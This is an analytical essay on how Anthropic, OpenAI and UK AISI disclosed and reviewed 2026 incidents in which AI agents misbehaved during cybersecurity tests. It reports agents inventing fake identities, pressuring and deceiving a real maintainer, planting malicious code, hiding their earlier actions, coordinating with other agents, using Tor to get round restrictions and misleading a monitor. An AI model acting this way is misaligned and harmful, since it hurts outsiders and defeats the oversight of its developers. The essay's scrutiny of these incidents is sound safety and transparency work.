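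Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview review a draft of the Opus 4.8 alignment assessment. Mythos Preview reported no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omissions, but it found places where the draft could have reflected what Anthropic knew more fully. For example, Opus 4.8 tended to stop early and present this as a matter of principle, and the reviewer wanted the draft to connect users' complaints about this more clearly to evidence from the model's internals. Anthropic published the review and broadly agreed with it. Asking a reviewer to look for omissions is a good idea, and few kinds of corporate report include anything like it. But the review could only compare the draft with what Anthropic already knew. The January incident was still undiscovered, so no reviewer of the draft could have noticed it was missing.

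Laboratories also have to decide whether to report the behaviour of versions they never released. Anthropic did so in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, whose alignment assessment it describes as wide-ranging. According to the card, all the severe incidents of reckless behaviour that Anthropic had observed involved earlier versions of the model, before some of its most effective training changes. In one, a simulated user had asked the model to break out of a sandbox, and the model leaked information in the process. Including these incidents was fairly open of Anthropic, which could have argued that a card about the final model need not cover earlier versions.

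The statement that only earlier versions were involved offers limited reassurance, because a version completed shortly before release has had less time to cause an incident. Staff had used the earlier versions extensively, and some outside pilot users had tried them too. Anthropic similarly said that Opus 4.8's worst behaviour looked milder than Mythos Preview's, perhaps partly because staff had used it less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. If problems take longer than a day to appear, the newest version will usually have the fewest recorded incidents.

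System cards can also miss incidents because Anthropic writes them for models it releases. The internal research model that broke into an unrelated company's system was a prototype Anthropic did not plan to make generally available. Without a separate incident report, Anthropic might have had no obvious place to describe what the model did. Incidents discovered after a card is published are easier to handle. The Mythos Preview card begins with a list of later corrections, and a company could add a newly found incident in the same way.

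### Deciding whose incident it is

A single run can involve the company that built the model, the organisation that ran the test, a contractor that supplied the environment, and the people affected. Each has part of the evidence and may have reasons to leave the reporting to someone else.

In the UK AISI case, the tester reported first. UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and manual analysis by experts, which would be impossible with 481 million. It also began checking its archive, and iTnews reported that it had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts.

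UK AISI's summary did not name the model that had invented the false identities. Anthropic confirmed it was Mythos 5, according to The Insider's Russian-language report, *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. Anthropic and OpenAI also each published their own account of the incident, according to Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*.

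OpenAI's account shows why it matters who describes an incident. The Insider reports that OpenAI described its model's two unsanctioned actions as reaching the internet in ways the main prompt had prohibited. iTnews reported further details from UK AISI's technical report. GPT-5.6 Sol had registered accounts with six providers of internet addressing and tunnelling services and got past four CAPTCHA puzzles meant to keep out automated users. It then put a malicious server online. The attack failed only because the server used a port that no real system would contact. OpenAI's summary may be accurate, but a reader who saw nothing else would have pictured something much milder.

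Contractors complicate the process further. The Irregular environment was misconfigured, but Anthropic had written the prompts and could have checked the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That seems best for readers too, because a developer that treats a contractor's mistake as the contractor's incident might never examine what its own model did with the opportunity the mistake created.

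### Getting agreement to release

Even after a company has decided to report an incident, other people's interests limit what it can publish. Anthropic cited the organisations its models had attacked as its reason for withholding most of the transcripts. Those organisations have a strong claim, because a transcript might reveal weaknesses they haven't fixed. But a developer can also give this reason for withholding details that mainly embarrass it, and outsiders can't tell which details were withheld for which purpose without seeing the text.

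Developers may also control what outside reviewers publish. On 5 November, METR released a report on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this project was separate from METR's investigation of the incidents. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

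Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they were extensive and made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would make the risks worse.

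Commercial sensitivity is a plausible reason to withhold findings about what makes AI research faster, but a weaker reason to withhold incidents. A record of Mythos 5 failing to buy a phone number would not help a competitor train a better model. Some incident transcripts contain working attack methods or details of the training process, which a company can reasonably remove, but commercial sensitivity would rarely justify removing most of the evidence.

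### What prompted disclosure in 2026

The three disclosures with the clearest dates suggest that finding an incident usually takes much longer than publishing it.

| Incident | When it happened | When staff found it | What led them to it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | From April | By 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| UK AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving through Tor | 4 August |
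| Anthropic's January incident | January | August | Assembling records for METR | 9 September |

UK AISI and Anthropic each published their first reports about a week after discovery, and even the January incident took less than six weeks to publish. Discovery took up to three days at UK AISI, more than two and a half months for the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, and about seven months for the January one. UK AISI was quicker because its security staff noticed the suspicious traffic while the tests were still running, whereas Anthropic was searching an archive. Live monitoring would probably do more than faster writing to help the public learn about incidents sooner.

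OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. When Anthropic later listed how its own incidents differed from that attack, it noted that the organisations its models had attacked had not detected anything. This implies that Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, in which case OpenAI was not the only party that could have made it public.

OpenAI's next disclosure came on 4 August, the day UK AISI published its report. According to The Insider, a configuration error at Irregular had also connected OpenAI's agents to the internet. Anthropic had named Irregular five days earlier in connection with a very similar error, so anyone could already have asked whether the contractor's other clients had the same problem. OpenAI had already widened its investigation after finding further escapes, and it may have been about to report the case anyway. An incident involving Meta's Muse Spark also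 came to light in 2026, and Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, groups it with these cases as evidence of weak testing environments and access controls.

In most of these cases, the company published after another laboratory's disclosure, a government tester's report or a request for records. Published incidents may therefore over-represent those that an outsider already knew something about or was about to look into. When an incident is confined to a company's own training systems, there is no victim or outside tester to report it. Anthropic's first three incidents are the best counterexample, because none of the affected organisations had noticed and the company could probably have stayed silent for some time. But Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

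It is risky to compare companies by the number of incidents they have published. If two laboratories each had ten incidents this year, and one found and published seven while the other barely searched and published two, the second would look safer. Written rules for choosing incidents would make the numbers easier to interpret. On 9 September Anthropic promised "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it", which suggests that its staff had largely decided case by case until then.

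## What does a reader lose when a known incident is left out, and when is delay justified?

Deciding case by case disadvantages readers. In September they could see fairly directly how, because UK AISI had already published its account of the incident Anthropic left out, and anyone could compare that evidence with Anthropic's conclusions.

### The September conclusions and the missing incident

Anthropic wrote in the introduction to its September assessment that "at no point did Claude attempt to coordinate with other agents" and that Claude "also never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". Thirty-six days earlier, UK AISI had reported that one agent left public messages "offering collaboration with other agents working on the same challenge", with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them. UK AISI also reported that when someone publicly challenged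 the malicious code, Mythos 5 "edited its earlier activity to appear harmless".

The two texts don't contradict each other, because Anthropic was writing about four other incidents. But the incident it set aside included both of the behaviours it singled out as absent. Some of its other conclusions would be less affected by including that incident.

| What Anthropic concluded about its four incidents | What UK AISI had reported about the fifth | Does the conclusion hold for all five? |
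|---|---|---|
| Claude did not try to coordinate with other agents | An agent offered to collaborate, and later agents used the accounts it left | No |
| Claude did not try to conceal evidence of its actions | Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity when challenged | No, unless "conceal" only means hiding things from the tester |
| Claude did not try to evade oversight | The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, but no agent tried to break out of the sandbox | Depends on whose oversight counts |
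| Claude had no goals beyond its task | The agent acted to complete its task | Yes |
| The incidents were not a new kind of misalignment | The behaviour was new to UK AISI | Unclear |

Whether the behaviour was new depends on how one classifies failures. Anthropic had described milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical. UK AISI's claim was mainly about severity. According to Scientific American, UK AISI wrote in its technical report that the Mythos 5 sequence was the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Inventing people to put pressure on a stranger might just be a severe case of recklessness, but the September assessment gave readers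 no analysis to help them decide.

Readers also got a narrower picture of how Mythos 5 misleads. Anthropic found no sign in the model's written reasoning, in the run it studied, that the model knew it was being misleading. UK AISI's worst run looks different. A diagram from the technical report, reproduced by Willison, includes a summary of the model's reasoning after a member of the public warned that its code contained malware. The model planned to post a comment from a second account a few minutes after its own denial, so that the comment would look like independent feedback. It then thanked the second account for its verification. According to SC Media, the model was trying to discredit the person who gave the warning, Sinan Can Demir.

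The evidence is mixed on whether Mythos 5 thought Demir was part of the exercise. But someone who read only the September assessment would think the model mostly misled itself, and would not learn that it also set out to mislead other people in UK AISI's test.

The exclusion also removed a useful comparison. In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said it had internet access. UK AISI's tests come close to that condition because the testers deliberately gave the agents access, and Mythos 5 still acted against outsiders. The tasks and prompts differed in other ways, so this is not a clean test, but it makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to the false statement that there was no internet access.

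Anthropic's simulations fill only part of the gap. Its list of severely harmful actions included faking an identity and deceiving a person, but not recruiting other agents or covering up earlier actions. Anthropic also ran a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could find notes that other agents had supposedly left on a message board. None of the released Claude models it tested carried out the attack. This is mildly reassuring about whether Claude follows other agents' notes, but the simulation did not test whether Claude would leave its own. Anthropic said it was still adapting its tests to settings with several agents.

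### Whether the omission was misleading

Anthropic's best defence is that its conclusions were accurate as written. They appear in a passage about the severity of "these incidents", only four paragraphs after the bracketed note about UK AISI's case, so a careful reader would know that the conclusions did not cover that case.

UK AISI's report was also public and easy to find. *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database, an independent catalogue of AI failures, links to the full technical report. Anthropic could hardly have expected to hide an incident that a government body and several newspapers had already described, and that Anthropic itself had discussed in August.

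The word "conceal" is harder to defend. When Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity, it was deceiving people on GitHub, but UK AISI still had the transcript. Alignment researchers often worry most about a model that hides things from its developer or tester, because those people could correct it. If "conceal" means only that, UK AISI's account contains no clear example. But Anthropic did not say whom it had in mind, and most readers would probably count altering a public record to hide malware as concealment. Outside a test, there might be no evaluator with a full transcript, and the person being deceived might be the only one in a position to notice.

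Two weeks before the assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described how OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board. To readers who knew of that attack, a statement that Claude never tried to coordinate sounds like a contrast between the two companies' models. The contrast was fair for Anthropic's own four incidents but not for Mythos 5 in general, and even in those four incidents Opus 4.7 had come across user accounts that Anthropic suspected other AI instances had left.

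The more serious objection is that people repeat conclusions without their caveats. A risk report might cite the September assessment as evidence that there was no coordination, and its readers would be unlikely to check the bracketed note. But at least one outlet, eWeek, mentioned the pending review when it reported the September simulation results.

The July post is a less encouraging example. Anthropic withdrew its main explanation of the incidents in September, but the post's only update is from 3 August and corrects the name of an evaluation. Anyone who follows an old link to the post gets the withdrawn explanation with no warning.

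Anthropic could have avoided most of the problem by adding a sentence beside the claims to say that UK AISI had reported both behaviours in tests Anthropic had not yet assessed. That would have required no new analysis. The omission was not dishonest, but the way Anthropic worded its conclusions made the missing incident seem less relevant than it was.

### How much nine missing runs could change

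Suppose a publisher covers *n* runs, finds some trait in *k* of them, and leaves out *m* others. A reader who knows nothing about the missing runs can conclude only that the trait appeared in at least *k* and at most *k + m* of the *n + m* runs. The width of that range, as a share of all the runs, is *m / (n + m)*, so studying the covered runs more closely does not narrow it.

In September, Anthropic covered seven runs and left out nine. A trait that appeared in none of the seven covered runs could have appeared in none to nine of the 16, or 0% to 56%. If Anthropic had left out only the January incident, which was a single run, the range would have been about six percentage points wide. The uncertainty is greater for Mythos 5 alone, because Anthropic covered one of its runs and left out nine.

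| Claude runs | Covered | Left out | Range for a trait absent from the covered runs | Minimum for coordination, after UK AISI's report | Minimum for concealment from outsiders, after the same report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 7 | 9 | 0 to 9 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Mythos 5 only | 1 | 9 | 0 to 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

UK AISI's report shows that both behaviours occurred at least once. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a commentary that draws on the technical report, adds that the coordination happened in a separate run from the attempt to plant malicious code. In that run, Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories and 33 software releases. At least two of the ten Mythos 5 runs therefore involved one of the two behaviours that Anthropic had not found in its own incidents.

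The minimum for coordination is probably too low. UK AISI wrote that "subsequent agents" used what the first agent had left, so at least two more agents took part. Whether those runs count depends on which models the agents were, and on whether using another agent's account is coordination or just opportunism.

At the other end of the range, nine out of nine is very unlikely. UK AISI catalogued 17 actions across the nine Mythos 5 runs. A commenter on security expert Schneier's (2026) blog post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* went through the technical report and listed seven actions in the worst run. That leaves ten actions for the other eight runs. Since each of those runs had at least one, at least six of them had exactly one.

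The commenter's list counts an entire multi-stage supply-chain attack as one action, so even a run with a single action could include some concealment, and all nine runs could have. But most of the nine were evidently much less eventful than the one in which Mythos 5 invented supporters and covered its tracks. The number of runs with real concealment is probably closer to one than to nine.

### Why this isn't a rate for ordinary use

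All 16 runs were counted because something had already gone wrong in them. The rate at which Claude coordinated in those runs might help explain what went wrong, but it wouldn't show how often Claude coordinates in general.

UK AISI's full set of tests offers a better denominator. It ran Mythos 5 43 times and found no unsanctioned action in 34 of those runs. An agent is known to have recruited others in one of the 43 runs, or about 2%. That figure comes from one exercise on two simulated networks over a few days, with internet access on and the developer's safety filters off. The runs also influenced each other. If one agent leaves accounts behind and others use them, a single unusual decision can affect several runs, so these 43 runs provide less evidence than 43 independent runs would.

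The prompts probably made a difference too. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the technical report identified five possible contributing factors. According to the same commenter on Schneier's blog, the system prompt told the models not to give up if their first approach failed. Schneier read the prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

If he's right, the rate would change with the prompt's wording, and a clearer scope might prevent much of the behaviour. But people giving a model an ordinary task rarely think to say that it shouldn't invent colleagues, and a model that treats everything unmentioned as permitted could cause trouble well outside hacking exercises.

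At least one similar case has occurred outside a test. In a post on its research into misaligned agents, Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous OpenClaw agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a public software library, to coerce him into accepting code he had rejected. This shows that an agent can put pressure on a real maintainer without being prompted by a capture-the-flag exercise. But it is a single event involving a different agent, and nobody has counted how many agents had their code rejected and did not respond this way.

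### What Anthropic released in the meantime

Anthropic published three system cards for new models between finding its first incidents and publishing its review of UK AISI's transcripts.

The card for Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July, the same day Anthropic identified its first three incidents. UK AISI's affected runs began a day later, so the card could not have covered them. Anthropic could not have investigated its own incidents properly without delaying the release. Its assessment comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 in simulated exercises appeared 47 days after the card.

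The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, one day after Anthropic had said it was analysing both its own incidents and UK AISI's, and eight days before it published the first of those analyses. The card already included some of what Anthropic was learning. According to the September assessment, one section of the card reports that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still sometimes showed biased reasoning, at a significantly lower rate than older models. Readers could therefore learn that the problem persisted, but the full account of its role in Mythos 5's incident came a week later.

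Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its card on 22 September, 13 days after the assessment and 31 days before the promised review. The September experiments had not included the model. By then, Anthropic had made its three simulated scenarios a standard part of testing before release, so Opus 5.5 should have gone through them. METR was also still investigating the four original incidents, under an agreement that ran for at least eight weeks.

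Anthropic had reasons not to hold everything back. Its tests suggested that the newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, so delaying them might have kept customers on a worse one. A review of what Mythos 5 did in July also provides little direct evidence about Opus 5.5. But Anthropic thought a training decision had contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, and understanding the worst incident could have shown which tests its successors needed. Customers had to decide whether to use the new models before they could see that review.

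The missing review mattered most to organisations using Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that the safety filters on its released models would add protection that its test runs had lacked, and that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three of the main incidents. But iTnews reported that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to invited organisations for defensive security work, did not have the filters built into Fable 5. At least in this respect, UK AISI's test conditions were closer to those customers' use than to the public's.

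eWeek reported that Anthropic had also kept its latest model out of UK pre-release testing. A pause is understandable after an incident during such testing, but while readers waited for Anthropic's analysis of UK AISI's findings, UK AISI could not check whether the newest model did the same things.

### Depth, and the explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic never explained why it left UK AISI's incident out of the September assessment, so readers can only infer the reason for that delay. It gave reasons for other gaps, and its experience in July is the best argument for taking more time.

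On 30 July, six days after identifying its first incidents, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) It argued that the models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, so when a configuration mistake gave them access, they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated. It also pointed out that its most recent model had stopped once it realised that its target was real. This made Anthropic cautiously optimistic that tighter controls on its tests and continued alignment work could overcome the problem.

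The configuration mistake was real, but closer study did not support most of the rest. Stronger evidence that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did, and the other model's decision to stop was hard to reproduce. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September.

If the incidents were purely operational failures, Anthropic would only need to isolate the tests and write clearer prompts, but if they were also alignment failures, it would need to change how it trains its models and find out why Mythos 5's excuses misled one of its monitors. Another laboratory that read the July post and fixed only its network settings would have missed the alignment failures. The extra six weeks of work clearly improved the analysis.

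The case for waiting is weaker than it looks, however, because the July post's account of what the models had done was mostly accurate, although Anthropic later added important details. Its explanation of their behavior did not hold up. This is a good reason to publish the events quickly and take longer to explain them.

UK AISI did roughly that. It published seven days after the first alert, so it had about as little time as Anthropic. It described what the agents had done, said its evidence about their beliefs was mixed, and left the question open. Anthropic made its early mistake by giving a verdict before it needed to.

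The depth of analysis required is still a plausible reason for deferring the UK AISI review. The nine missing runs would have more than doubled the number of runs in the assessment. Such runs are also long. Those in Anthropic's own incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the timeline of UK AISI's worst run covers 34.5 hours. Anthropic's main methods involved stopping a transcript at many points, questioning the model and replaying what came next. Doing that badly for nine more runs might have produced another explanation that later had to be withdrawn.

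But Anthropic could have published a short assessment of UK AISI's runs, marked as preliminary, as it did for the January incident. It could have reported whether Mythos 5 wrote about the people it contacted as real, and left the harder questions for later.

The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues gives some idea of what is possible in a few weeks. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published on 26 August, 44 days after the last events they covered, and stated which dates were in scope and what OpenAI's redactions meant for their conclusions. Anthropic published its September assessment 43 days after UK AISI's incident ended. It seems reasonable that the analysis was unfinished by then, especially as staff were also studying four other incidents. The review appeared on day 87, and that delay is harder to judge without knowing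 when the work began.

### Protecting the people affected

Anthropic said it withheld most transcripts in July to protect victims. Protecting victims is probably the strongest reason for a short delay. In UK AISI's case, malicious files and reusable accounts were on a public website, and publicity could have led other people to them.

Before publishing, UK AISI notified GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and helped notify the users Mythos 5 had contacted. According to SC Media, AISI's first report did not name Demir or the software project. All of this happened within a week.

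By September, protecting victims could justify removing names or withholding a transcript, but no longer withholding the whole analysis. In its treatment of Opus 4.7, Anthropic analysed the attack in detail without naming the company. In July it had published before reaching one of the three affected organisations. It evidently thought a careful description could be safe before everyone affected had been reached, which seems right if the description doesn't help anyone find the victim.

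### Other people's evidence and inquiries

UK AISI ran its tests on its own systems, so Anthropic may have needed its help to get complete records. A developer that has seen only part of a transcript should wait, since the rest could reverse the meaning of what the model did. But UK AISI had said on 4 August that it was working closely with Anthropic, and by 31 August Anthropic described its own analysis as under way, so Anthropic presumably had at least some of the material. Trouble getting the rest could explain a delay into September, but only Anthropic and UK AISI would know whether it did.

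Parallel inquiries could be another reason for delay. UK AISI was studying the same events and intended to arrange a review by METR. If Anthropic had published its interpretation first, it might have influenced the other groups, and their agreement would then have been much weaker evidence that the interpretation was correct.

This concern is real, but it did not stop Anthropic from publishing a long interpretation of its own incidents on 9 September, just as METR was beginning to investigate them. Investigators can also protect their independence without delaying publication, for example by writing down their conclusions before they read anyone else's. If publication had to wait for every inquiry to finish, its date would depend on the slowest one.

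### Security and future tests

A laboratory might want to fix a weakness before describing it. If a report explains which monitor failed and why, someone could exploit the same weakness in a system that still relies on that monitor. A delay of days or weeks to make a specific repair is easy to defend.

In September, Anthropic disclosed how Mythos 5 had misled one of the company's monitors and said it would improve the monitor soon. It had added another monitor in the meantime, which may have made disclosure safer. Since Anthropic was willing to publish that weakness, security is not a very convincing reason for saying nothing about UK AISI's runs, unless those runs revealed something worse.

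Publication can also spoil future tests. Transcripts posted online may end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on them might recognise the test and behave well there without behaving any better elsewhere. This is a good reason to withhold a task's solution or its exact files.

Protecting future tests is a poor reason to withhold findings that people have already discussed in public. UK AISI published the exact prompt from its tests, which Schneier compared favourably with what OpenAI and Anthropic had released. Anthropic later published the full Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident so that other researchers could build on its work. Both organisations apparently decided that outside scrutiny was worth the risk to future tests. Once the prompt and a description of the behaviour were public, delaying Anthropic's interpretation would have done very little to protect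 those tests.

### Legal exposure and embarrassment

Anthropic didn't cite legal risk in its July or September posts, but someone there very likely considered it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the summer's incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations to collect their logs, check whether they could reconstruct an agent's instructions, credentials and contacts with outsiders, and use the results to inform contracts and insurance. A lawyer giving that advice would probably want to read an alignment assessment before it was published, particularly one that discusses whether a model knew it was harming real people.

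Legal exposure can explain a delay without justifying it to readers. The company's interest in avoiding a damaging statement may conflict with the public's interest in an accurate one. The case for delay is stronger if publication would interfere with a police investigation or harm a victim's own claim, but nothing in the public accounts suggests either. Anthropic had also already published fairly damaging statements about itself, writing in September that its models had taken harmful actions against real systems for hours and that removing certain exercises from Mythos 5's training had been a mistake.

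Those admissions also make it seem more likely that Anthropic left out UK AISI's incident because of ordinary time pressure than because it made Mythos 5 look worse. A company trying to protect the model's reputation would have had little reason to describe the model as an outlier or to publish the run that worried it most. It would also have been odd to mention the missing incident and promise to assess it.

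Still, readers had to work this out for themselves. If Anthropic had said that it was waiting for records, or that nine long transcripts needed another month, readers could have judged whether the delay was reasonable and noticed if it lasted longer than expected.

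## Were the promised reviews published, and what did they add?

Anthropic kept its promise to review UK AISI's transcripts, 44 days after making it. Its record on its other promises is harder to judge, partly because few had a deadline. It made several of them on 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). UK AISI made comparable promises about its own testing and reported on them in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

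| Promise, with any deadline | Date made | Outcome | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will assess UK AISI's transcripts (no date) | 9 September | Published 23 October | 44 |
| Anthropic will release a redacted transcript of the package upload (within a week) | 30 July | Public by 9 September | At most 41 |
| Anthropic cannot release its other transcripts yet (no date) | 30 July | Six of seven still withheld on 9 September | Open at that date |
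| METR will investigate Anthropic's four incidents (eight weeks at first, extendable) | 9 September | Completion unclear | First term ended about 4 November |
| Anthropic will set up regular reporting with "clear criteria" (no date) | 9 September | Unclear whether it has started | Unclear |
| Anthropic will publish a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Published by March, when METR reviewed it | Under two months |
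| OpenAI will follow up on the Hugging Face attack | 21 July (date of disclosure) | Outside inquiry published 26 August | 36 |
| UK AISI will make three security changes before resuming its riskiest cyber tests | 4 August | Reported as done 1 October | 58 |

The package-upload transcript had the tightest deadline, 6 August. On 9 September Anthropic wrote "We are releasing this transcript publicly", which sounds like a first release and would have been nearly five weeks late. But Anthropic could have been describing a fuller version of something it had already put online.

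The 44 days for UK AISI's transcripts are the time Anthropic took to fulfil its promise, not the time the work took. Anthropic told Axios on 4 August, 80 days before the review appeared, that it was already conducting its own investigation. On 31 August, 53 days before the review, it said it would share more in the coming weeks.

It is even harder to tell whether METR's investigation is overdue. Its initial term ended around 4 November if it began when Anthropic announced it, but Anthropic had said METR could have as much time as it needed. METR's report of 5 November was about the speed of Anthropic's AI research, so it doesn't fulfil this promise. METR's separate review of UK AISI's incident started later. On 23 October, Järviniemi and colleagues were still sharing the transcripts with METR.

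The regular reporting process matters most for future incidents, but its status is the least clear. In September Anthropic said it was establishing a process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour beyond what its system cards report, with criteria for what it reports and when. Published criteria, or a report on an incident that no outsider had already disclosed, would show that the process is in place. The October review doesn't show this, because Anthropic had promised it separately and UK AISI had already made the incident public.

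UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of its test designs before restarting them. On 1 October it reported that it had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity, although more security work remained. UK AISI was judging its own compliance, but its promise was harder to forget because it couldn't run tests it wanted to run until it had made the changes. Anthropic's promise had no such condition, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 while the review was outstanding.

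### Anthropic's review of the nine runs

The October review covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic studied in depth the transcript in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a GitHub project, and discussed the other eight in a separate chapter.

The most informative result comes from replaying the primary transcript from a particular point. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13% under similar conditions.

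The attack was evidently typical of Mythos 5 once it had reached that point. By contrast, Anthropic had found that when investigators restarted its internal research model, the model rarely repeated its reassuring decision to stop.

But the 83% applies only once Mythos 5 has reached the point where the replays start, so it isn't the chance that the model will attack somebody during a hacking exercise. UK AISI described one attack of this kind in 43 runs. Most runs presumably never reached a comparable point, because the model solved the task, got stuck elsewhere or tried something different. The replays measure what the model decides at that point, which is what an alignment assessment should examine, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model will get there.

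The 83% is also easy to confuse with the 82% from Anthropic's September simulations, but the two are close only by coincidence. The 82% counted any severely harmful action over a whole simulated run, while the 83%, from October, counts the start of one specific attack from one moment in a real transcript.

The comparison with other models is also limited because those models had to continue a history that Mythos 5 had written, including its plans and its interpretation of the evidence. A different model might re-examine this reasoning because it is unlike its own, which would make the model look more careful than it would have been on its own run. Or it might treat the plan as its own past work and follow it, which would make it look worse. More replays would make the percentages more precise, but the percentages would still describe only one moment in one run.

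Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Kumari reports a similar claim about the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. These claims seem plausible for filters that look for hacking, but less plausible for a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning, like the one Mythos 5 had already misled.

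### UK AISI's parallel investigation

Järviniemi and colleagues published their own investigation on the same day. The two analyses were separate, although some press coverage called them a joint review. The groups had worked closely together, discussing their findings as they went, and a small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. Agreement between them is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had never spoken.

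UK AISI's method relies on compaction, a routine feature of long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the record gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The investigators produced a summary at the point in the run where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and added information to it as though the model had learned it earlier. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it questions about the project's maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator without internet access generated the replies that would have come from the outside world.

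The additions implied or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with 16, Järviniemi and colleagues saw it continue the attack in every attempt.

They then added a section telling the model not to attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. With so few attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 31%. This is alarming for an explicit prohibition, but it is a large drop from attacking in every attempt. Facts about the maintainer did not change what the model did, while an instruction usually stopped it, much as Anthropic had found with Opus 4.7. Anyone running these models should probably write prohibitions rather than explanations, and have another safeguard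 for when a prohibition fails.

The instruction not to attack was in a compaction summary. It might have worked better in the prompt, where UK AISI acknowledges an operator would normally put limits. The summary also still described the attack the model had been preparing, which made the instruction less clear than it would have been at the top of the task. In one of the three failures, Mythos 5 reasoned about this contradiction.

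This appears to conflict with the September findings. In the package incident, an explicit statement that Mythos 5 had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. UK AISI's explicit statements about the maintainer did not stop the GitHub attack. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic inserted its statement close to the decision, whereas UK AISI's were part of a long summary, and Anthropic had also found that reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. But the two attacks differed in other ways, and neither group tested this explanation directly.

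### Saying one thing and doing another

UK AISI's most striking result is the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. The investigators questioned the model in one branch and let it carry on with the task in another, so the model that carried on had not first agreed that an attack would be harmful. The Indian Express wrongly reported that the model agreed to this "and subsequently proceeded" with the attack.

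A less sinister explanation is that the models may not have considered whether anyone would be hurt until they were asked, as can happen to a person absorbed in a difficult task. Across the models UK AISI tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued to an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

That explanation can't cover every case. In one run, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a public discussion, told itself to be careful, and then decided that the situation was "presumably staged". UK AISI suspects that the model's alignment training carries over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but it lacked the information about training needed to check this. If this is right, interviewing a model is a poor way to find out how it will behave on such tasks, and interviews are a large part of most alignment assessments.

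UK AISI also examined the models' reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for an AI coding assistant, as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent. But many human developers also use coding assistants and keep such files, so the file is not evidence for that conclusion.

The investigators listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted them in each model's answers. Every model made some of these arguments, and Mythos 5 made the most. All of the arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and UK AISI found no clearly invalid argument that he was real. Mythos 5 did worse than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. UK AISI calls this motivated reasoning, close to what Anthropic had called biased reasoning in September, and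 thinks the most likely motive is to complete the task.

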